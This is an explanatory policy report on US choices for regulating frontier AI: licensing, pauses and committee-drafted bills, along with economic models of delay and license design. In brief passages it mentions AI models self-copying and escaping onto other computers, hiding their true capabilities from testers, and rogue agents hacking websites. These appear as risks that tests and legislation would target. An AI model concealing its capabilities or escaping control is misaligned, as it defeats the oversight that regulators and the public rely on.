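# Licensing, Development Pauses and Committee-Led Legislation for Advanced AI

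## The three options and where each came from

Since 2023, legislators in the United States and elsewhere have argued over how to govern the most capable artificial intelligence systems. In Washington, the debate has narrowed to three options. Congress could require developers to get a license before they build or release such a system, or order them to stop building for a time. Or it could let its standing committees, the permanent panels that each handle certain kinds of law, write a framework in the ordinary way. All three options reached Congress between March and June 2023. As of early December 2026, with a new Congress due to sit in January, none has produced a federal law on these systems.

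### The terms

A license is permission that a developer must obtain from a regulator before a specified act, such as training or releasing an AI model. Nuclear power is the usual example, since a utility cannot start building a reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees. Registration is weaker because a company only has to notify the regulator, which cannot refuse. Lobbyists in Washington, for example, register with the House and the Senate, and neither chamber can reject a registration because it considers the lobbyist unfit.

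A pause is a temporary halt to a defined activity. It can be voluntary, as when an airline grounds its own planes for a few days to inspect an engine part. A moratorium is a pause imposed by law, such as when a town council stops issuing building permits for a year while it rewrites its zoning rules. A ban has no planned end. For example, federal law has banned leaded gasoline in ordinary road vehicles since 1996.

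In committee-led legislation, the standing committees with jurisdiction over a subject draft, hear and amend a bill before the full chamber votes. Richard Durbin, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023, gave an example at a committee hearing transcribed in *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He said that the week before, the committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children through social media, all by unanimous roll call.

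Most AI proposals of this kind aim at frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. That definition is too vague for a statute, so each bill sets its own test, usually a compute threshold. The law applies once a developer uses more than a stated amount of computation to train a model. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a common threshold is 10^26 FLOPs. One top-end AI chip of 2023, running continuously at about 10^15 operations a second, would take about 3,000 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would take about four months. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill of 2026, covers only developers that train models above this threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called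 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill used the same figure and reserved its strictest requirements for developers earning at least $500 million a year.

Compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators in May 2023 that a compute threshold was the easiest to set, but that they would have to adjust it, lowering it if algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent, but admitted that this was harder.

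### How a bill moves through Congress

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber's presiding officer, advised by the parliamentarian, refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. AI often falls under several committees. On the morning Altman testified to a Judiciary subcommittee, the Senate's Homeland Security Committee held its own hearing on the use of AI in government, and Senator Marsha Blackburn said the Commerce and Judiciary committees would have to decide how to move forward on data privacy. In the House, a bill that falls under several committees can be referred to more than one, and any of them can hold it up by not acting on it.

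The chair decides whether a committee acts on a bill, and most bills die at this stage. If the chair takes it up, the committee usually holds a hearing, where members question witnesses. Members change the text later, at the markup, where they go through the bill, vote on amendments and then vote on whether to report it to the full chamber. A markup does not settle much by itself. Senator Amy Klobuchar told the same subcommittee that her bill to let news publishers negotiate with Google and Facebook would have to go through markup "again in June". Unfinished bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and their sponsors have to start over.

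In the House, the majority controls the agenda and can pass a bill with a simple majority. The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, where the leader asks to take up or pass a bill and a single objection blocks the request. The leader can still bring the bill up without unanimous consent, but ending debate then normally takes 60 of 100 votes, and the process takes days of floor time that the leader may want for other business. One senator therefore can't defeat a popular bill outright, but an objection can have much the same effect if the bill is nobody's first priority. Both chambers must agree on identical text before the bill goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

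Durbin thought this a poor fit for the subject. The founders, he told the May hearing, had created the Senate to "slow things down".

### March to June 2023

The pause was the first of the three options to be proposed. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released earlier that month. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

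The laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared, independently audited safety protocols, strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and a very high bar for software that its own makers could not fully explain. The letter leaves open what should happen if nobody had met that standard when the six months ended. It also gives no way to measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4", which a statute would need.

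Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, is listed first in the Future of Life Institute's sample of prominent signatories, and the total number of signatories has since reached 31,810. The signatories said explicitly that they did not want to pause AI development in general. But at the May hearing Senator Josh Hawley described the letter as a call for a moratorium on any further AI development, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed it, corrected him.

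The letter also lists what governments should set up in the meantime, including new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. The institute followed it in April with a policy paper titled *Policymaking in the Pause*, and in October it joined the group Encode Justice in an open letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. So the best-known advocates of a pause wanted licensing too. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Nobody can say when either condition would be met, so this is closer to a ban than to a pause.

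Altman proposed licensing on 16 May 2023, in testimony before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, including tests of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

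Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea and compared it to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission. Marcus preferred the Food and Drug Administration as a model. Under his proposal, a developer would have to make a safety case, an argument that a system's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would review it before wide release. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. But when Graham pressed her on whether such tools should need a license, she conceded, "some of them, potentially, yes".

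Senator Mazie Hirono said that she could not picture a licensing scheme for anything so vast. Altman replied that he wanted licensing for the systems that might come as the field approached artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that can match people across most intellectual work, and not for the models of 2023. His request made AI licensing famous, and it came from a company that expected to build those future systems.

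Hawley then asked all three witnesses whether they would support a six-month pause. Marcus said that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and would rather hold back wide deployment until developers had good safety cases. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, but he objected to the design, asking whether everyone would then pause for another six. He wanted standards that a model must meet, "not a calendar-clock pause". He did expect that developers would one day find something they did not understand and would need to stop. His objection therefore applies to a pause with fixed dates and has little force against one triggered by a dangerous finding.

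Altman's support for licensing did not last. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the 2023 hearing with one before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, where he said that requiring prior government approval would be "disastrous". The institute, a think tank that opposes licensing, thinks the shift in tone and policy on AI under the new administration was probably part of the reason.

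The third option came from Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, in a speech at a Washington think tank in June 2023. He called his plan the SAFE Innovation Framework, for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability, with innovation as the "north star". The prepared text, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, proposes neither licensing nor a pause. Schumer came closest to discussing a pause when he rejected the view of people who would rather "turn back".

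Committee-led legislation entered the debate through a leader who thought committees were too slow to do the job alone. He said hearings with five minutes of questions per member would never produce the right policies, so he would add a series of expert forums. But he also said committees "must continue to be the key drivers" of the response. Axios likewise reported that the forums would inform the work and committee chairs would still have to propose the bills.

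### What a law contains, and how Congress makes it

Two of the three proposals, licensing and a pause, are things a law could require. The third, committee-led legislation, is a way of writing the law, and the result could include licensing, a pause, both or neither. A senator who says "no licensing, let the committees do their work" has chosen a procedure but left open what the law will require.

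A licensing requirement or a pause would normally pass through committees anyway. Leaders can bypass committees, for example by attaching text to a bill that has to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes members of both parties trying to do this with limits on chip exports in the annual defense bill. Nobody has enacted a licensing requirement or a pause this way, and a new regulator would be a large addition to a defense bill.

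Still, the choice of procedure affects what a law requires, because committees have tended to write lighter duties. The Congressional Research Service's survey *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that much of the legislation proposed since 2023 emphasized voluntary guidelines, best practices and companies' reports of their own testing. Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning artificial intelligence since 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defense bills.

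This evidence covers the bills that members introduced and the few that passed, so it cannot show that committees stripped out stronger duties. Members may have proposed only what they thought could survive. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman, are a prominent exception, as they later proposed their own licensing framework. But the lean toward lighter duties has continued. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would limit state lawmaking on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but not on permission before training. The subjects it covers are a fair guide to what its sponsors think a federal law should cover.

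The word "moratorium" can be confusing here because it refers to two different policies. A moratorium on AI development stops companies from building something, while a "moratorium on state AI laws" stops state legislatures from regulating those companies. People who want one usually dislike the other. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill in 2025, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed a milder form, with federal law displacing state law for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

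### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, put the margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll is limited evidence of a mandate to act on AI, because the question combined AI with data centers, which can be a local dispute over land and electricity. It also doesn't show whether voters preferred a license or a pause.

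Congress also hasn't settled who will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats kept Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills but has no power to mark them up.

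President Donald Trump wants light federal rules and few state ones. On returning to office, he revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's actions against state laws is a statute.

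The clearest sign of how Trump might receive a stronger bill is his administration's response to Utah's frontier bill. In February 2026 the White House told a state senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, whose main duties were to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Republican had written the bill, and it required far less than a license would. The White House may have objected partly to states acting at all, so its opposition does not prove that Trump would veto the same duties in a federal law. But it is hard to imagine him signing a licensing act or a moratorium.

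No federal frontier-model law exists. On 2 December, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but it will lapse when this Congress ends. Trahan is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws and require audits and disclosure when developers use AI systems to help build new ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

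Some outside groups want more, including the Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders that has asked for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Democrats would need Republican votes to pass any of these bills. They have 56 senators, four short of the number that can end debate, and to override a veto they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

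## Weighing the cost of delay against the harm avoided

Licensing delays a model while a regulator reviews it, and a pause delays every developer it covers. Leaving the work to congressional committees delays the law instead, so developers carry on in the meantime. Before drafting a bill, legislators can compare these options by asking how long each would hold AI back, what would be lost through the delay and how much harm it would prevent.

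### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator judging a new AI model can mistakenly restrict a safe one or permit a dangerous one. Stricter rules make the first mistake more likely and the second less likely, and only better evidence reduces both.

Permitting a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a safe one, because the harm is harder to reverse. If the regulator holds back a safe model for six months, the public goes without it for that time and the regulator can then approve it. If the regulator permits a model that helps someone release a new pathogen, withdrawing the model won't stop the pathogen from spreading. But restricting a safe model can do permanent harm too. If the model would have sped up work on a cancer drug, some patients will die who would have lived.

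Waiting is more valuable when the harm would be irreversible, provided that somebody learns something in the meantime. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a $50 trillion catastrophe, and six months of testing would catch half of the dangerous cases. Testing then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $500 billion, so a delay that costs $275 billion is worthwhile. If the developer could shut the model down after a tenth of the damage, the same testing would be worth only $50 billion, and the delay would no longer be worthwhile. If the tests could not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, the delay would do little more than postpone a catastrophe.

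### The break-even rule

The general rule behind that example is that a delay pays if:

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > benefits forgone

Dividing the benefits forgone by the loss gives the break-even point, the smallest fall in probability that would justify the delay.

Suppose world output is $110 trillion a year and the AI systems a law would hold back would add 0.5% to it, or $550 billion a year. A six-month delay would then forgo $275 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, the delay would have to reduce its probability by 0.55 percentage points to break even, for example from 3% to 2.45%. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates, and changing them can change the result greatly.

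| Change to the example | Benefits forgone | Break-even fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $275 billion | 0.55 |
| Delay of 45 days | $68 billion | 0.14 |
| Delay of two years | $1.1 trillion | 2.2 |
| AI gain of 2% of output a year | $1.1 trillion | 2.2 |
| Loss of $5 trillion | $275 billion | 5.5 |
| Loss of $500 trillion | $275 billion | 0.055 |

Whether a pause is justified depends on how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe, so a high starting risk is not enough. A pause that begins and ends with a 20% risk fails the test. The starting risk does set a limit, since no delay can remove more risk than there is. On these figures, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3% should reject the six-month delay, however good the safety work.

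Delay also forgoes only some of AI's benefits. A pause on training leaves existing models on the market, so the only benefits lost are those newer models would have added. A licensing requirement may forgo more benefits than the review period alone would if it discourages developers from starting at all.

### What the rule leaves out

The example treats AI's benefit as a fixed amount each year. If AI instead raised the growth rate by half a percentage point, a six-month delay would leave output about 0.25% lower in every later year. With underlying growth of 2% and a discount rate of 4%, that loss is worth about $14 trillion today, and the break-even fall rises to about 27 points, which almost no delay could achieve. But this calculation includes the delay's effect on every later year while counting the catastrophe's damage only once. A catastrophe that ended civilization would eliminate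 all output in every later year, compared with the 0.25% lost to the delay, so the break-even fall would drop back to about 0.25 points.

The rule also adds everyone's gains and losses together, although developers and their customers collect much of the gain and the harm could fall on people who never used the product. It assumes, too, that waiting reduces the danger everywhere. If a rival continues development, the probability of harm falls by less, and the country that waited still forgoes the benefits.

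### Learning while waiting

Some economic models include this learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy where each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some can't switch back.

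Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) a year. A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain today exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck, and the sectors that could do the least damage should switch first.

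Acemoglu and Lensman then assume a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, a 50% chance that a sector gets stuck with the new technology, and damage of one to five times the sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption across the economy should take about 40 years if the new one grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when the future gains are large. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

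These long paths depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nothing is lost by waiting at first. With these figures, the model gives no adoption anywhere for about 18 years in the slower-growth case. Learning is slow too, as six months without a disaster lowers the probability of one only from 20% to 19.6%. The model therefore supports adopting AI gradually over decades, but it only weakly supports a six-month pause, unless people use the six months to learn something that waiting alone would not reveal.

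It also assumes that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. If they learn about AI's dangers mainly by using it, slow adoption also slows learning. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest it might justify experiments in a few sectors.

They argue for regulation because firms bear only part of the damage the technology causes and so adopt it too fast. They favor taxes that differ by sector, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safe. Both measures are closer to the rules for specific uses that IBM's Christina Montgomery requested from senators in 2023 than to a halt in training.

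In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Their regulator doesn't know what the developer knows, or how much more the developer likes risk than the public does. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. This limit caps how far the technology can scale up in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives. Because nobody can undo the scaling, going slowly keeps open the option of stopping later.

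The proof assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap perfectly. A six-month halt is not such a cap because it ends on a fixed date regardless of what anyone has learned. A licensing threshold that an agency could raise or lower comes closer. Committees could write such a cap into a statute, but they would have to let an agency revise it.

### How much risk growth is worth

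In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has the same chance of killing everyone each year. As people get richer, they value another year of life more and another dollar less. They should run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

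For the United States today, Jones puts that value at about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. If the risk is 1% a year, growth divided by risk is 10, and people should run the AI until rising incomes have raised the value of life from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which the value of life already exceeds, so they should never run it.

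How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money fades. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years. If they survived the one in three chance of extinction, they would end up 55 times richer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1, which economists also use, the benefit fades faster, and people should stop after 4.5 years. They would then be 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

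Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. With near-logarithmic utility, 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 35%. With a coefficient of 2, the limit is 4.9%, and even infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit at 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

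Jones says he made up the yearly risks and left out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk falls. His limits therefore apply to a risk that time can't reduce. Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to pauses. After an August 2025 correction to the code, the model's results showed that some pause was worthwhile for certain inputs.

Jones's figures also show that $50 trillion is far too low for extinction. He cites a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. At that value, the deaths of some 340 million Americans alone would amount to a loss of $3,400 trillion, and a six-month delay would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 12,000. But the same value must also apply to any lives AI might save, which would raise the cost of delay.

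### When to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the effects of delay in lives instead of dollars. About 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in six months. If superintelligence could have prevented all those deaths, a six-month delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

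Bostrom counts only the years of life left to people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would raise their life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97%. If it added only 20 years to each life, launching it would raise their life expectancy only if that chance were below about 33%.

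That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then assumes that safety research lowers the risk each year and asks how long to wait. The table gives some of his results, which do not discount the future. Progress of 10% means a year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Safety progress per year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
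|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. A shorter wait is enough if research reduces the risk quickly, and waiting is pointless if research makes no progress.

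Some of the short waits depend on a simplification. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, a constant rate that gives them an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With that rate, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of the eight months in the table. That is probably too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the 2.5% rate considerably overstates how many people would die in the first few years of waiting.

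Leaving out future generations also favors an early launch, since they would lose everything to extinction and little to a few years' delay. Bostrom says in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best timing, all things considered, would depend on factors he doesn't cover. Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI in *Full speed ahead* and calls that position abhorrent, but Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

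His most useful result for legislators is that, in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to quickly build a system capable enough to be dangerous, then wait months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results, early if the tests go well and late if they don't. On this view, the 2023 open letter asked for a pause too early. But the argument only works if people can recognize the dangerous stage when they reach it, and can still stop.

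Whether a delay is justified depends on how much a month of safety research reduces risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who has to write the rules before knowing this. Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has proposed capping each company's risk of catastrophe at, for example, 1% a month. Without more safety research, the strongest model in Gan's scenario would pose 57 times the risk allowed by a cap of about that size. A lab that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17 months to get under the cap. The whole project can last at most 30 months, because development at full speed takes 18 months and the lab's lead over a rival allows 12 months of delay. The lab can stay within both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes,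 and nobody has measured how productive it is.

One policy that Gan tests puts all computing power into safety research first and then follows the full-speed development path, which delays every milestone by the length of the safety phase. Because the lab's computing power keeps growing during that phase, development then needs a smaller share of it, and the lab puts the rest into safety research. The policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet both limits. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. That fall of 67 percentage points would pass any version of the break-even test above, but the 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment, not a measurement. Gan also points out that existing models remain dangerous during a pause. If developers stop training but do no extra safety research,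 the pause only adds months of exposure to that danger.

### Converting time into capability

The length of a delay in months means little unless we know how much AI would have improved in that time. One common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the time horizon was doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time.

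With a four-month doubling time, growth over a delay of *m* months is a factor of 2^(*m*/4). That is about 1.3 for a 45-day license review, 2.8 for a six-month pause, and 64 for two years, the length of a Congress. The longer the delay, the more the doubling time matters. If the doubling time were seven months, the six-month factor would fall to 1.8 and the two-year factor to about 11.

The factor means something different for each option. A pause that works would put off growth by a factor of roughly 2.8, along with whatever good the better models would have done. For a license, the factor is an upper limit on the growth put off, since a developer can work on its next model while the regulator reviews the last one. For a committee bill, the factor of 64 is how much models would improve while Congress was still writing the bill. A rule based on what models could do when the bill was introduced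 might fit poorly by the time it took effect.

Nobody can currently check the longer projections. METR, the nonprofit that developed the measure, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that started at 16 hours and improved by a factor of 64 would handle tasks of 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work. A model that can handle tasks 64 times longer also isn't necessarily 64 times more likely to cause a catastrophe, so that factor can't be used directly in the break-even rule. Someone still has to judge what people, or the models themselves, could do with the extra capability.

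## Drafting a license: what needs permission, from whom and on what test

A legislator who thinks a delay is worth its drawbacks still has to decide what developers need permission for, who grants it and what they have to prove. These choices matter more than whether the bill uses the word "license". A license can work like a pause if the regulator is slow and has no deadline, and it is only registration if the regulator can't refuse anyone.

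On 8 September 2023, less than four months after Altman testified to their subcommittee, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal announced a framework that called for licensing. Blumenthal's office published it as a short outline. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year. The bill the two senators introduced two years later, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), contains no licensing requirement.

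| Choice | Framework, 2023 | S. 2938, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of advanced general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Regulator | New independent body | Department of Energy |
| Before release | Hold a license, which depends on running safety programs | Take part in federal testing and supply information on request |
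| Penalty | Enforcement by the new body and private lawsuits, with no amounts | At least $1 million a day |
| End date | None | Seven years, unless Congress renews the program |

Hawley and Blumenthal had earlier asked for a license, but in S. 2938 they asked for the evidence needed to design one. The Energy secretary would test a model and report on its dangers, but could not refuse to approve it because it tested badly. Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025), still considered the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to become an active one. That is plausible, because the secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including "licensing requirements".

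Even this weaker version has stalled. The *S. 2938* page on the bill tracker LegisLetter lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Both senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### What needs permission

A law can license the developer, the training run, the release or the use. Licensing the developer requires the fewest decisions, since one license covers every model the company makes. It suits questions about the company itself, such as whether it can protect its models from theft, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

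The 2023 framework leans toward licensing developers, because its conditions concern the programs a company maintains. Its wording is loose, though, since companies would "register" with the oversight body, which would also have to issue licenses. The Center for AI Policy, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, read this as requiring companies to apply for and receive a license, and supported it. A bill would have to specify whether it licenses companies or models, because a company license might last for years, while a model license requires a new decision for each model.

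Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposed a much more demanding company license in October 2026. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a plan modeled on the oversight of national banks. A new federal authority would charter AI companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would have to approve larger ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release. Jayapal has not yet turned the plan into a bill or defined "AI company". If approval by Congress means passing a statute, each large developer would have to get through the process that has stopped nearly every AI bill so far.

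Licensing the training run catches danger earliest, but the regulator has no finished model to test and can judge only the developer's plans and security. Anderljung and colleagues compared licensing development with licensing release in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early academic design. They considered a release license closer to practice in other high-risk industries. But they thought it might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm, partly because someone could steal or leak a model before its release, so they suggested adding a development license. They did not want either license for the models of 2023, since the burden could exceed the risk.

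S. 2938 focuses on release. Under the bill, a developer deploys a system when it sells, releases or otherwise provides access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so internal use does not count. The developer would still have to take part in testing, but the ban on deployment would not stop it from running the system internally. This is a serious gap, because an AI agent running on its developer's computers can break into someone else's. Hawley and Blumenthal's letter to congressional leaders, quoted by Solender, cites swarms of rogue agents hacking into public websites.

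Licensing specific uses of AI works best where the harm comes from a known application, such as facial recognition, which the 2023 framework also covers. It does little against deliberate misuse, since a person planning a cyberattack won't apply for a license. For catastrophic risks, the best combination is probably a security check before training and a test of the model before wide internal use or release.

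### Which models the law covers

S. 2938 applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold like this goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the same capability takes 10^26 / *g*^*t* operations. The table also shows how many of the 2023 chips from the earlier example are needed to do the training in about four months.

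| Years from now | Threefold yearly improvement | Chips | Sixfold yearly improvement | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,100 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 370 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |

After two years, a developer could build the dangerous model with a ninth or a thirty-sixth of the computation that triggers the law. These rates are assumptions, and the computation needed for dangerous capabilities may fall at a different rate than for others. A fixed threshold would still cover the first developer to reach a new capability, as long as the leading companies kept training above it, and this would give the government some warning of the danger. But the law would miss the smaller developers that followed a year or two later.

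One remedy is to let the regulator update the threshold. S. 2938 lets the Energy secretary propose a new definition, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. That requires both chambers and normally the president's signature, so changing the number would be about as hard as passing the original bill. Congress could instead let new definitions take effect unless it voted to block them. The regulator could then act in time, but it could also extend the law to companies Congress never meant to cover, or raise the threshold to help a favored company.

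Congress could also write a schedule into the statute that divides the threshold by three each year without anyone's approval. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years.

Testing for capabilities addresses the danger more directly, and Altman preferred it in 2023. S. 2938 defines "artificial superintelligence" by capability, as systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify themselves in ways that escape human control. The bill uses this definition to set research tasks for its testing program, not to decide which developers the law covers. The definition would also be a poor trigger for licensing, because two testers could easily disagree about what counts as "most domains". Any capability test comes too late to decide whether a training run needed permission,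 and testers can miss abilities that users later bring out with better tools. Systems might also conceal abilities from testers, and the bill lists "hiding its true capabilities" among the behaviors the program should look for.

Other drafters base coverage on the developer's size. A House discussion draft of June 2026 applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Anthropic has proposed covering developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The spending test is an improvement because a well-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model before it has any customers.

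Size tests spare small companies the paperwork, but they also exempt the followers that a compute threshold misses. In the sixfold case, a company with 280 chips would probably fall below every limit in Anthropic's proposal. Both proposals still have to define a large or frontier model, so they don't avoid the aging problem. A better rule would use compute to decide who must notify the regulator. The regulator could then require a license from anyone below the threshold whose model matched the tested capabilities of a licensed one, though it would first have to find those models.

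### New agency or existing department

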